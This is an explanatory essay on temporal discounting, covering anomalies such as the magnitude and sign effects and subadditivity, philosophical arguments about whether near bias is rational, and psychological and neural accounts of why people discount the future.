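Exponential, hyperbolic and β-δ discounting all assume that the weight on an outcome depends only on its delay. Several well-known patterns contradict this. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues illustrate them in *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022) with choices that involve waiting a year or two.

People discount large amounts less than small ones, which is called the magnitude effect. Someone might prefer $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefer $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the first choice means that the weight she gives to next year is below 0.91, and the second means that it is above 0.91. A different utility function could reconcile the two choices, but only if a 10 percent increase raises utility by a larger proportion when the sums are large.

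People discount losses less than gains. This is the sign effect, which Ruggeri and colleagues call gain-loss asymmetry. Someone who prefers receiving $500 now to $550 in a year may also prefer paying $500 now to paying $550 in a year. If she discounted losses as much as gains, she would put off the payment. Present bias makes the sign effect harder to explain, since a present-biased person should be especially keen to postpone a payment.

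The delay-speedup asymmetry occurs even when the two choices involve identical amounts and dates. A man is offered $500 now and declines to wait a year for an extra $50. But if he instead expects $550 in a year, he declines to give up $50 to have the money now. Both times he is choosing between $500 now and $550 in a year, so no formula that considers only amounts and dates can predict both answers. He seems to treat whichever option he was offered first as already his, and to want good compensation for giving it up.

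Subadditivity means that people discount more over a period when it is divided into parts. Suppose a woman gives an outcome in one year 0.8 of the weight of an immediate one, and an outcome in two years 0.8 of the weight of one in a year. These answers imply that an outcome in two years has 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the weight of an immediate one. If she gives it a weight of 0.7 when comparing the two directly, her answers are subadditive. No discount function D can produce this pattern, because D(2) always equals D(1) multiplied by D(2)/D(1). Some researchers attribute subadditivity, along with hyperbolic choices in general, to calculation errors.

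Subadditivity, the tendency to discount more over a period when it is divided into parts, can be mistaken for a falling discount rate. Suppose a woman discounts by 20 percent in each of two years when asked about them separately, so her rate is constant. A researcher who asked only about delays starting today might find a weight of 0.8 after one year and 0.7 after two, and would conclude that she discounts the second year by only 12.5 percent. To tell subadditivity from a falling rate, the researcher has to compare periods of equal length that start at different times.

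Ruggeri and colleagues tested for all of these patterns in 13,629 people from 61 countries. They scaled the sums to local incomes and started by finding roughly how much each person required to wait a year. Americans, for example, first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. If someone refused $550 but would wait for $600, the later questions were based on $600. One was a choice between $500 in 12 months and $600 in 24, which tests for a preference reversal. Another was a choice between $500 now and $700 in 24 months, which tests for subadditivity.

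Every pattern appeared in every country. Of all participants, 54 percent showed at least one pattern, 33 percent showed more than one, and only 2 percent showed four. Gain-loss asymmetry was the most common, appearing in 40.1 percent of people and ranking first in 49 of the 61 countries. The magnitude effect appeared in 13.8 percent and subadditivity in 10.7 percent, though the criterion for subadditivity was stricter. Differences between countries accounted for no more than 8 percent of the variation in any of the four main patterns, which include preference reversals.

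These patterns are therefore not peculiar to American students, though 46 percent of the sample showed none of them. The study may have undercounted anomalies, because a person who takes the earlier money in every question can't show a reversal, however steeply her discount rate falls. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in countries with high inflation discounted gains more steeply but mostly showed fewer anomalies, probably for this reason. The study may also have overcounted them, because it used only one or two questions per pattern, so a careless answer could look like an anomaly. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers recruited mainly online and excluded almost half of the original responses, many of them incomplete or too fast. The study is therefore better evidence that the patterns exist around the world than of exactly how common they are.

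## Reasons for valuing the future less, and whether they justify it

A discount function describes how steeply a person discounts but not why. The woman who values $80 in ten days at $40 may be allowing for risk, for what she could do with the money in the meantime or, over a longer delay, for how much she will have changed. Any of these could be a good reason to discount, and some predict a curve of a particular shape. Philosophers disagree about whether any time preference that remains after accounting for such reasons is a mistake.

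### The risk of losing the reward

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting by a bush for raspberries to ripen. At any moment a flock of crows may arrive and eat them all. Suppose the crows are equally likely to come at any time, with a hazard rate of λ per day, so that the chance of their coming in a very short time Δ is λΔ. If we divide a wait of t days into n short steps, the chance that the berries survive every step is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the steps get shorter. The bird should therefore multiply the value of the ripe berries by

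D(t) = e^(−λt).

This is exponential discounting with δ = e^(−λ). If λ is 0.1 per year, a reward ten years away has a weight of e^(−1), or about 0.37.

In practice, neither a bird nor a person waiting for money is likely to know the hazard rate. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou worked out how someone should discount if she knows only that the rate is constant. She should take each possible rate, find the chance that the reward would survive at that rate, and average the results, giving more weight to likelier rates. Sozou assumed an exponential prior, which means that before she has any evidence her probability density for a rate λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low rates are the likeliest, high ones are possible, and the mean is k. The average is

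D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is Mazur's hyperbola. With a k of 0.1 per year, a reward has a weight of 0.50 if it is ten years away and 0.17 if it is fifty years away. For someone who knows that the rate is 0.1, the weights are 0.37 and 0.007.

Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains the result with the example of a deal that has lasted 80 months. Such a deal is probably safe, so it will probably last to 100 months too. In Sozou's model, the expected hazard rate for a reward that has survived to time t is k/(1 + kt), which equals the hyperbolic discount rate at that delay. With k at 10 percent a year, the rate falls to 5 percent after ten years. Other priors also make the discount rate fall with delay, but only the exponential prior gives exactly this curve.

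Sozou's account requires people's confidence in a promise to fall hyperbolically with delay. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports a test of this. According to Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, people's estimates of their chance of getting a delayed reward did fall this way, and those whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. This supports the idea that doubt contributes to discounting, but Sozou's account needs evidence that doubt is the only cause, with no role for a simple dislike of waiting.

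### Learning during the wait

Averaging over possible hazard rates explains why someone might, on the same day, be impatient about next week and patient about next year. Sozou thought it also explained preference reversals, but Ahmed (2018) points out in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that it doesn't, because the person learns about the hazard rate as she waits.

Suppose the woman with a k of 0.1 per day discounts only because she doubts she will be paid. She prefers $80 in forty days to $50 in thirty. If thirty days pass without anything going wrong, her expected hazard rate falls from 0.1 to 0.1/(1 + 3), or 0.025 per day. The $80 is now ten days away and worth 80/(1 + 0.025 × 10), or $64. That is more than the $50 she could take immediately, so she still prefers to wait. Like some of Halevy's students, she is time-consistent although her preferences are not stationary.

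If she learned on day thirty that the hazard rate really was 0.1 per day, the $80 would be worth about $29, and she would be right to change her mind and take the $50. She would still be time-consistent, because time consistency requires her to keep to a plan only if she has learned nothing new.

If a larger reward could have come early but hasn't, it can make sense to switch to a smaller one that is due sooner. Dasgupta and Maskin give their blackbird a second bush, with blackberries worth more than the raspberries but due later. The bird can watch only one bush at a time, and either fruit may ripen early. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 units and due in ten days, while the blackberries are worth 15 and due in twenty. The crows' hazard rate is 0.1 per day, and at the start each fruit has a 4 percent chance of ripening on any given day before it is due. The blackberries are then worth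 about 5.6 units and the raspberries about 4.7, mainly because the blackberries will probably be early. If nine days pass and neither fruit has ripened, the raspberries are due tomorrow and worth about 9.1 units. The blackberries could still be eleven days away and are worth about 7.8, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution has given animals and people urges that suit situations where rewards may arrive early. The same urges would mislead them when the delays are fixed, as they were for Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons, whose large meal never came early. This explanation depends on which rewards tend to arrive early. If only the nearer reward could have come early during some period, and it didn't, the animal would have less reason to switch to it.

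### What else the time could bring

Even a certain reward has an opportunity cost if the person could earn or find something else while waiting. Story and colleagues show that this can produce either a hyperbolic or an exponential discount curve. At simple interest of 10 percent a year, $50 earns $5 every year and becomes $100 after ten years, so an investor should value $100 in ten years at $50 now. In general, the investor should multiply a delayed sum by 1/(1 + kt), where k is the interest rate and t is the delay in years, which gives a hyperbolic curve. If the interest compounds continuously, $100 in ten years is worth only about $37 now, and the multiplier is the exponential e^(−0.1t). Most savers can reinvest their interest, so the exponential curve usually applies.

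Uncertainty about future interest rates can also lead to hyperbolic discounting. Said describes a 2009 result by Doyne Farmer and John Geanakoplos that if interest rates change by random proportional steps, the best discount function approaches a hyperbola at very long delays. This could matter for a decision about the next century, but not for one about the next ten days, because interest over ten days is negligible.

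For a foraging animal, the cost of waiting is the food it could have found elsewhere. Suppose the animal maximizes its food per second, and even an "immediate" item takes m seconds to obtain. An immediate item worth r and an item worth R that takes d seconds longer are equally good when

r/m = R/(m + d),

so the later item's value is multiplied by 1/(1 + d/m). This is the hyperbola again, with k equal to 1/m. If every item takes at least five seconds, one that takes five seconds more is worth half as much.

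A forager that follows this rule can also reverse its preferences, as real animals do. But Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons had nothing to gain by reversing theirs, because each trial lasted a minute whichever key they pecked. They might have been following a rule that works outside the laboratory. Dasgupta and Maskin raise the more theoretical difficulty that it isn't clear why an animal should maximize its rate of reward instead of its total reward.

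Story and colleagues also give an example in which what a person loses by waiting depends on the day. A lawyer who charges by the hour can queue for a good lunch at a café or buy a duller one straight away at a sandwich bar. Suppose the good lunch is worth 30 units to her, the dull one is worth 20, and the queue takes up half an hour in which she could do work worth 20. On a weekday, the café lunch is then worth a net 10 units, so she should buy the sandwich. On a Saturday, when she has no clients, she should queue. An observer who knew nothing about her job might conclude that she becomes more patient at weekends.

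Someone who queues for lunch gives up the same other activities however good the lunch is. If those activities are worth 5 units, waiting halves the value of a reward worth 10 but takes only 5 percent off a reward worth 100. Dasgupta and Maskin note that this would explain the magnitude effect. The explanation works best when waiting prevents someone from doing other things. It works less well for a person expecting a check in a year, who can do other things in the meantime.

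### Mortality and evolution

Unlike other hazards, death ends every future reward at once. Story and colleagues argue that an animal's risk of dying depends on its condition, so a starving animal has good reason to discount more steeply than a well-fed one. The starving animal may not live to eat a larger meal later.

In a 2009 paper cited by Cohen and colleagues, the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson argue that evolution selects for discount rates tied to mortality and population growth. For example, an animal might be able to have one offspring either this year or next year. If 2 percent of adults die each year, it has a 2 percent chance of dying before it can breed next year. If the population is also growing by 1 percent a year, an offspring born next year will make up a slightly smaller share of it. Natural selection should therefore favor animals that discount later offspring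 by about 3 percent a year. Robson and Samuelson also show that selection can produce present bias if some events, such as famines, raise the whole population's risk of death at once.

In this simple case, a rate of 3 percent a year removes less than 0.1 percent of a reward's value over ten days, whereas the woman with the $80 discounts her reward by half. Steeper discounting might have evolved through urges that suit particular dangers, as in the story of the blackbird, but that explanation depends on those dangers rather than on average death rates.

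Even a complete evolutionary explanation would not show that people ought to discount. A tendency can help an animal leave descendants without being good for the animal, and a person may not care how many descendants she has. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* notes that Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan even use an evolutionary debunking argument as part of their case for neutrality between times. According to such arguments, if we can explain why a preference feels right without assuming that it is right, the feeling is poor evidence in its favor.

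### A changing self

Discounting could also be reasonable because people change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the English philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters about a person's survival is two psychological relations between her present and future selves, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief or character trait, and it is stronger when there are more of them. Continuity consists of an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of eighty may have few direct links with herself at twenty, but she is still continuous with that younger self if each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

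Ahmed quotes the argument that Parfit built on this distinction. In outline, it runs:

1. Connectedness and continuity are what give a person reason for special concern about her own future.
2. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods.
3. When one of the grounds for concern is weaker, it can be rational to be less concerned.
4. So a person can rationally care less about her more distant future.

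According to this argument, weaker connections to one's future self justify discounting, and delay matters only because those connections tend to weaken with time. Different people could therefore discount at different rates. Someone with Alzheimer's disease, for example, could reasonably discount more steeply than someone whose memory and character are stable.

*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) cites work by Oleg Urminsky suggesting that people's sense of connection to their future selves helps explain how much they discount. This would explain some of their impatience but not justify it.

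Podgorski doubts that weaker connections to our future selves justify caring less about the future. He imagines a student about to go through an intense political phase and then return to her earlier views. She will be more like her present self in five years than in one, so on Parfit's argument she should perhaps care more about the later year. He also asks why a pleasure should matter less because the person who enjoys it has different beliefs or has forgotten some of her past. We wouldn't think it fair to give other people's suffering less weight because they don't share our opinions.

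Defenders of the argument can appeal to a case by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more good years, but it would erase her memory and completely change her character. McMahan expects most of us to doubt that she should take it, and thinks the best explanation is that we discount the life of someone so weakly connected to her. Podgorski suspects that most people would take the treatment. He adds that anyone who refused might do so because she is attached to her present projects and the people she loves now, rather than because she cares less about her future pleasures and pains.

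His own example removes this complication. To survive an illness, Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that, for a day, will change his personality and erase all memory of his past. The operation will take one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it under the pill's influence. He is only weakly connected to the man he will be under the pill, so on Parfit's argument he has reason to choose the two-hour operation. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation. If that is right, and it is hard to disagree, weak connectedness is a poor reason to discount pain, whatever it implies about plans and projects.

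Ahmed's objection is mathematical. Suppose half of a woman's connections to her present self are memories and half are character traits, and that each day she loses 50 percent of the memories and 20 percent of the traits. Tomorrow she will have 65 percent of the connections, the day after 44.5 percent, and the day after that about 32 percent. She keeps 68 percent of the total from tomorrow to the next day, but 72 percent over the following day, because more of what remains is traits, which fade more slowly. As with Sozou's hazard rates, a mixture of fast and slow decay makes the discount rate fall with delay.

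Sozou's learner avoids preference reversals because she becomes more patient as the reward survives. A person who discounts for connectedness does not. Each morning she has a complete set of current memories and traits, so the steep part of the curve starts again from that day. Ahmed uses exaggerated numbers to show how this can leave her worse off. On Monday, Alice values a unit of well-being on Thursday at 0.8 units on Wednesday, so she accepts an offer to give up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday. On Tuesday, when Wednesday is closer, she values a Thursday unit at only 0.2 Wednesday units, so she agrees to give up 40 units on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday. Together, the two trades leave her with 10 fewer units on each day.

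| | Well-being on Wednesday | Well-being on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

She has made herself worse off on both days. She could avoid this by becoming more patient as she gets older, but Ahmed sees no reason why the length of her past should affect how much she cares about her future. The objection would also fail if all of a person's connections faded at the same rate, though that is unlikely for anyone.

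Ahmed concludes that discounting of this kind is plausibly irrational. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender (2018) rejects the general principle behind this conclusion. He thinks the best case for treating exponential discounting as the rational standard is deeply flawed, and argues that other forms are often rational. Still, Alice ends up with less of something she wants on both days, so anyone who defends her preferences has to explain why that doesn't count against them.

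### Whether the remaining time preference is rational

Philosophers call time preference near bias, and they apply the term to postponing pains as well as to hastening pleasures. (Whether one generation may discount the well-being of later ones, which Mogensen discusses in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, is a separate question, because there the people who choose are not the people who bear the cost.)

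Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, invents a man called Proximus who has this bias. Proximus often chooses a much worse pain later over a mild pain soon. Suppose he can have a pain of 10 units today or 15 units in a year, and he gives next year half the weight of today. He counts the later pain as 7.5 units, so he chooses it. Parfit assumes that Proximus knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and doesn't wish he were different. The last assumption matters because many people with the bias regret it, as the Scottish philosopher David Hume said he might.

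Many philosophers have thought that Proximus is making a mistake. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick stated the usual rule as "a smaller present good is not to be preferred to a greater future good". Frank Ramsey, writing in 1928 about how much a nation should save, called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. John Rawls held that distance from the present is no reason to favor one moment over another. Ramsey's explanation doesn't fit Proximus, who imagines next year's pain perfectly well, so Proximus's critics need a different argument.

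One relies on a principle from Sullivan's book *Time Biases* (2018). Applied to near bias, it runs:

1. A rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give her no reason to prefer one thing to another.
2. Whether an experience comes soon or late is an arbitrary difference.
3. A near-biased person's preferences depend on this difference.
4. So near bias is irrational.

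Ordinary tastes are consistent with the first premise. Someone who chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla usually does so because she likes the taste more, which is a good reason. Proximus has no comparable reason, since next year's pain will hurt more than the earlier pain would.

Sullivan's other main principle is that a rational person wants her life from now on to go as well as possible. By choosing 15 units of pain over 10, Proximus knowingly chooses a worse life. Podgorski argues that a demand for pure self-interest is too strong, because it would also condemn someone who sacrifices her own comfort to help a friend or make a work of art. We could require only that people care about their own lives to some extent, but Proximus meets that requirement, since he cares how bad his pains are as well as when they come. To rule out his concern with timing, a critic has to show that timing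 is an arbitrary thing to care about, so the objection depends on Sullivan's principle about arbitrariness.

The best-known reply comes from Hume, who denied that reason tells us what to want. A desire may rest on a false belief, or lead someone to choose ineffective means, but otherwise reason can neither support nor condemn it. He held that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". A follower of Hume would therefore reject the first premise of the argument from arbitrariness. On this view, Proximus has an unusual preference but has made no mistake. He has no false beliefs, and if he discounts at a constant rate, he also keeps to his plans, so nobody can exploit him as they exploited Alice.

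People who disagree with Hume can also defend Proximus. Podgorski describes a view on which we have reasons for some desires, but a desire we have no reason for is still permissible, much as an action is morally permissible when no moral reason counts for or against it. On another view, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Proximus wants his pains to come later, so delaying them is good for him in one way, and this gives him a reason to postpone them.

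These defenses are difficult to accept because they allow so much else. Podgorski imagines a man called Garfield who cares more about pain on Mondays than on other days. He chooses an operation without anesthetic on a Tuesday over the same operation with anesthetic on the Monday before, though pain feels the same to him on both days. Most people would think something has gone wrong with him. But if rationality places no limits on which times Proximus cares about, it is hard to see how it could place any on Garfield. Podgorski thinks the argument from arbitrariness is about equally strong against both men, so anyone who excuses Proximus but condemns Garfield needs to find a difference between them.

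The most natural criticism of Proximus is that a pain is no less painful because it is further away, and Parfit calls this an excellent argument. But a pain is also no less painful because someone else feels it. This raises a problem for critics who believe that each of us should pursue our own interests. They think it rational to care who feels a pain, so Proximus can ask them why it isn't rational to care when he feels it. They can answer that the pain next year will still be his, while a stranger's pain will not. Parfit agrees, but replies that this shows only that time and personal identity are different, not that one matters and the other doesn't.

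Most of us also care whether pain is in the past or the future. Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where patients have a painful operation without anesthetic and then take a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse can't remember whether Parfit is the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today. He would much rather have had the ten-hour operation, even though that means more pain in his life as a whole, and he expects that most of us would agree. Our lack of control over the past can't by itself explain this preference, since we would also be relieved to have an unavoidable torture behind us.

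If this preference is reasonable, the timing of a pain sometimes matters, so a critic of near bias needs a special reason why it doesn't matter within the future. *Against Time Bias* (Greene and Sullivan, 2015) argues that it is untenable to reject near bias while accepting a bias toward the future, and that anyone who rejects near bias should be completely neutral between times. Complete neutrality gives a critic a consistent case against Proximus, but it also means that the patient in the hospital should hope to learn that his operation is still to come.

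## Mental processes that produce discounting

Researchers disagree about what happens in the mind of a woman who takes $50 now over $80 in ten days. She may have good reasons, but she probably doesn't calculate a hazard rate. Brain processes that favor immediate rewards might override those that favor waiting. She might perceive long delays as shorter than they are, or fail to foresee how useful the later money will be. She might also find the question hard and give a rough answer. Several of these processes could make her look like a hyperbolic discounter even if her real discount rate is constant or zero.

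### One value signal or two

The β-δ model gives extra weight to immediate outcomes, and some researchers have looked for a matching division in the brain. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) scanned the brains of 14 students while they chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40, which would arrive anywhere from the same day to six weeks later. In some choices the earlier certificate was available that day, and in others both were delayed.

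The scans showed more activity in regions that respond to rewards, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, when one certificate was available that day. Regions linked to deliberation, such as the lateral prefrontal cortex, were active during every choice. Students tended to choose the later certificate when these regions were more active than the reward regions. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system responds mainly to immediate rewards, as β would require, while another weighs rewards at every delay, as δ does.

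Kable and Glimcher (2007) tested this interpretation in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*. They offered people $20 immediately or a larger sum after a delay of six hours to six months. The immediate offer stayed the same, so any change in brain activity from one choice to the next had to come from the delayed option. They used each person's choices to estimate a discount curve, then compared the curve with that person's brain activity.

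Activity in the reward regions fell with delay as fast as the person's own valuations did, quickly in impatient people and slowly in patient ones. It would have fallen faster than the valuations if these regions responded mainly to immediate money. The match suggests that they carry a single signal of how much the person values an option, whenever it is due.

A single signal can also explain the 2004 result. For someone whose k is 0.1 per day, $20 today is worth $20 and $25 in two weeks is worth about $10. If both payments are delayed by another two weeks, they are worth only about $8 and $7 to her now. Her reward regions should therefore be more active during the first choice simply because its options are worth more to her.

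In a 2010 follow-up, Kable and Glimcher added 60 days to both options. People discounted about as steeply as before, and activity in the same regions again matched their valuations. Defenders of two systems can cite a 2007 experiment in which McClure and colleagues gave thirsty people squirts of juice or water within minutes and again found a stronger response when a squirt was available immediately. But an immediate drink is also worth more to a thirsty person, so the result doesn't rule out a single signal.

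The idea of two separate valuations has therefore lost support, but the deliberative regions still seem to affect choices. Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then took immediate rewards more often, though they rated the rewards as attractive as before. The region may help people act on a valuation that other regions compute. This looks more like Böhm-Bawerk's weakness of will than a second discount rate. The β-δ model doesn't require two valuation systems, since a single system could also give extra weight to the present.

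### How long a delay feels

A constant discount rate can also look hyperbolic if people apply it to the felt length of a delay instead of its length on the calendar. Suppose a delay of t days feels as long as

τ = (1/a) × ln(1 + at)

days. If a is 0.1, ten days feel like 6.9 and forty feel like 16.1. Now suppose the person discounts at a constant rate of a per felt day. The weight she gives to an outcome at delay t is

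D(t) = e^(−aτ) = e^(−ln(1 + at)) = 1/(1 + at),

which is Mazur's hyperbola with k equal to a. She gives a weight of 0.5 to an outcome in ten days and 0.2 to one in forty. The ten days between day thirty and day forty feel like only 2.2 days to her, so she readily waits through them.

Zauberman and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, asked people to mark on a line how long delays of a few months to a few years felt, and to say how much more they would want in return for waiting. The marked lengths grew much more slowly than the actual delays. When the researchers recalculated discount rates using how long the delays felt to each person, most of the decline in the rates at longer delays disappeared.

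However, if felt time depends only on distance from today, the result is still an ordinary discount function, which can't explain subadditivity. The account can explain it if people compress each interval separately, wherever it starts. The person above would then give a weight of 0.5 to each of two successive ten-day waits, for a combined weight of 0.25. When she considers the twenty days as a single wait, they feel like 11 days and the weight is 0.33.

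In *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, Read (2001) found that people discounted more over two years when he divided the period into three eight-month parts, but they didn't discount the first part more steeply than the last. On this version of the account, delaying both outcomes equally shouldn't make people more patient, so the account can't explain present bias where that exists.

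Choices alone can't show whether people are more impatient or feel the delay as longer, because doubling k in Mazur's formula has the same effect as doubling the delay. *Perceived temporal distortions may explain the effect of precarity on intertemporal choices* (Mitra and Srivastava, 2025) reinterprets five studies in which people made more impatient choices after losing income or facing sudden costs. If their discount rates stayed the same, the delays must have felt 6 to 54 percent longer in four of the studies, and more than four times as long in the fifth, which had people imagine losing a job and being evicted. In perception experiments, unexpected images and sounds also seem to last 5 to 35 percent longer than expected ones, but how long a brief stimulus feels is a poor guide to how long a year will feel. To support the account, researchers have to measure felt time separately, as Zauberman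 and colleagues did.

### Choosing by similarity

The Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein doubts that people calculate present values at all. Rubinstein (2003), in *“Economics and Psychology”?*, proposes that they compare the two options in three steps:

1. If one option offers more money sooner, they take it.
2. If the options are similar in one respect but not in the other, they ignore the similar one. When the dates are similar, they take the larger sum, and when the sums are similar, they take the earlier date.
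3. If neither step settles the matter, they use some other criterion.

This can produce the usual preference reversal. "Today" and "in a year" seem very different, so a person has to weigh the year's wait against the extra money. "In ten years" and "in eleven years" seem much alike, so she ignores the dates and takes the larger sum.

Rubinstein designed three experiments in which this procedure and hyperbolic discounting make different predictions. He ran the first in 2002, randomly giving 456 students in Tel Aviv and Princeton one of two questions. One group chose between $467.00 in June 2004 and $607.07 a year later, and 55 percent chose to wait. The other chose between $467.00 on June 16, 2005 and $467.39 the next day, and 46 percent chose to wait.

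A hyperbolic discounter who won't wait one day in 2005 for 39 cents should be at least as unwilling to wait for 39 cents on each of the 365 days before it, because those days are nearer. She should therefore refuse to wait the whole year for less than 365 × $0.39, or $142.35, and the payment on offer was only $140.07. Each student answered only one question, so the experiment can't identify who would have been inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least 9 percent of the students would have agreed to wait a year for $140.07 and refused to wait a day for 39 cents. The similarity procedure explains this easily, since $467.00 and $467.39 are almost the same sum.

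The second experiment involved Princeton students, many of whom answered two questions two weeks apart. In one, 54 percent chose $997 in November over $1,000 in December. In the other, only 34 percent chose four payments of $997 over four payments of $1,000 that each came a month later. The last pair of payments in the schedules was the same as the pair in the single choice, so a hyperbolic discounter who gives up $3 to get that payment a month earlier should do the same for the three nearer ones. Of the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 took the earlier payment in the single choice but the later schedule of four.

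In the third experiment, students imagined buying a stereo. When the purchase was 60 days away, 43 percent refused to delay it by a day for a $2 discount. When the purchase was tomorrow, only 31 percent refused to delay it by 60 days for a $120 discount, also $2 per day.

These results count against both exponential and hyperbolic discounting, including any version in which the rate stays constant or falls with delay. They support the similarity procedure less strongly, because it doesn't specify in advance which sums or dates will seem similar. To explain the second experiment, Rubinstein has to assume that $997 and $1,000 seem less similar when each is paid four times than when each is paid once. This is plausible, but he could have assumed the opposite if the results had gone the other way. The procedure also doesn't specify its third step, which covers many of the choices that discount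 functions are meant to predict.

### Imperfect foresight

Gabaix and Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* (2022) turns Böhm-Bawerk's point about incomplete imagination into a model of someone who has no time preference but can't see the future clearly.

Suppose a reward t days away will give a woman u units of utility. She doesn't know u, so she imagines the reward and forms an estimate, s. The estimate is right on average but has a random error with variance σ_ε² × t, so the error is zero for an immediate reward and tends to be larger for a distant one. She also knows how good rewards of this kind usually are, so before she imagines this one, she expects a value of μ, with variance σ_u². Both the error and the possible values are normally distributed.

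Her best guess is an average of s and μ in which each counts in proportion to its precision, or one divided by its variance:

best guess = [s/(σ_ε²t) + μ/σ_u²] / [1/(σ_ε²t) + 1/σ_u²]

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ_ε²t, and writing α for σ_ε²/σ_u², gives

best guess = (s + μαt)/(1 + αt) = μ + (s − μ)/(1 + αt).

Suppose that μ is zero, so that rewards and disappointments are equally common. If many people face the same reward, their errors cancel out and the average of s is u. Their average guess is then u multiplied by

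D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

This is the same hyperbola. Here α is the noise-to-signal ratio, or the variance that one day of delay adds to the forecast divided by the variance in the true value of such rewards.

Suppose that α is 0.1 per day and that the reward will be worth 80 units in ten days. The forecast error at that distance then has the same variance as the rewards themselves, so the woman gives equal weight to her estimate and to zero. On average, she values the reward at 40 units. She cares as much about 80 units in ten days as about 80 units today, but she expects to get fewer than 80.

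The hyperbola depends on the assumption that the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay. More generally, the discount rate falls with delay whenever this variance grows at a steady or slowing pace. The discount rate would be constant only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider unrealistic.

In the model, people can also value some rewards more when they are further away. If a typical reward is worth 1 unit and a particular one will be worth half a unit, someone who sees it only vaguely will guess a value closer to 1. The same process can make people underestimate a large loss. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who can swerve now and lose 2 units, or hit a pothole and lose 4. Most potholes cause a loss of about 1, and she can barely see this one from a distance, so she gives her own impression a weight of one-tenth and relies on the typical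 loss for the rest. On average she expects to lose 1.3 units, so she drives straight on, even though she may care just as much about damage a few seconds away as about damage now.

#### Reversals without a wish for commitment

In this model, people can change their minds because their information changes. Suppose the woman with an α of 0.1 chooses between rewards that will be worth 50 and 80 units, with the second due ten days after the first. Suppose also that the variance of such rewards is 900. If the first reward is thirty days away, her guesses average 12.5 and 16. Because the guesses are noisy, she has only a 58 percent chance of preferring the larger reward. If she chooses when the first reward is available immediately, she sees its value of 50 exactly, while her guess for the second averages 40. She then has a 75 percent chance of taking the smaller reward.

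A sophisticated present-biased person would pay to prevent this reversal, but the woman in the model would not. She expects to know more later, and better information helps her on average across the choices she might face, even though it leads her to take the worse option here. She behaves much like a naif, who mispredicts how he will weigh the future, but she always gives the future equal weight and is wrong only about what it contains. The model could therefore help explain why markets offer so few pure commitment devices.

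#### When people should be more patient

Anything that makes forecasts more accurate should make people look more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite several findings that fit this prediction. In an experiment by Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova, people who had an extra hour to think before dividing up a tedious task chose more patiently than those who had to decide at once. Other researchers found that people became more patient when prompted to picture the period in which the reward would arrive, and less patient when they had been drinking or had to keep other things in mind. When Jeffrey Liebman and Erzo Luttmer taught older workers how delaying retirement would raise their Social Security payments, the share who were working a year later rose by four percentage points.

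People can also be expected to think more carefully about large sums, which could explain the magnitude effect. The same person should be more patient about familiar matters than unfamiliar ones, as monkeys are more patient in a foraging task than in an abstract one. Patience would then vary with the situation instead of being a fixed trait.

Most of this evidence is also compatible with other explanations. For example, drinking might weaken self-control, and picturing a holiday might make it more enjoyable to look forward to. The model is more convincing for some rewards than for others. A student choosing a degree may have little idea what it will do for her in twenty years, but someone offered $80 in ten days usually knows well what $80 is worth to her. For poor foresight to make her discount it by half, which corresponds to an α of 0.1 per day, her forecast would have to be so poor that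 its uncertainty was as wide as the whole range of possible rewards.

### Hyperbolic answers without any delay

People may also give hyperbolic answers because the comparison is difficult. Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, suggest that a person who is unsure how much a delayed payment is worth to her moves her answer toward some default, such as half the amount, and so reacts too little to the length of the delay.

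For example, suppose someone's true valuation falls by 4 percent a month, or 39 percent a year, and her answer is an average of this valuation and a default of 50 percent, weighted 0.6 and 0.4.

| Delay | True value of $100 | Her answer | Yearly discount rate her answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $96 | $78 | 95 percent |
| 1 year | $61 | $57 | 43 percent |
| 7 years | $3 | $22 | 19 percent |

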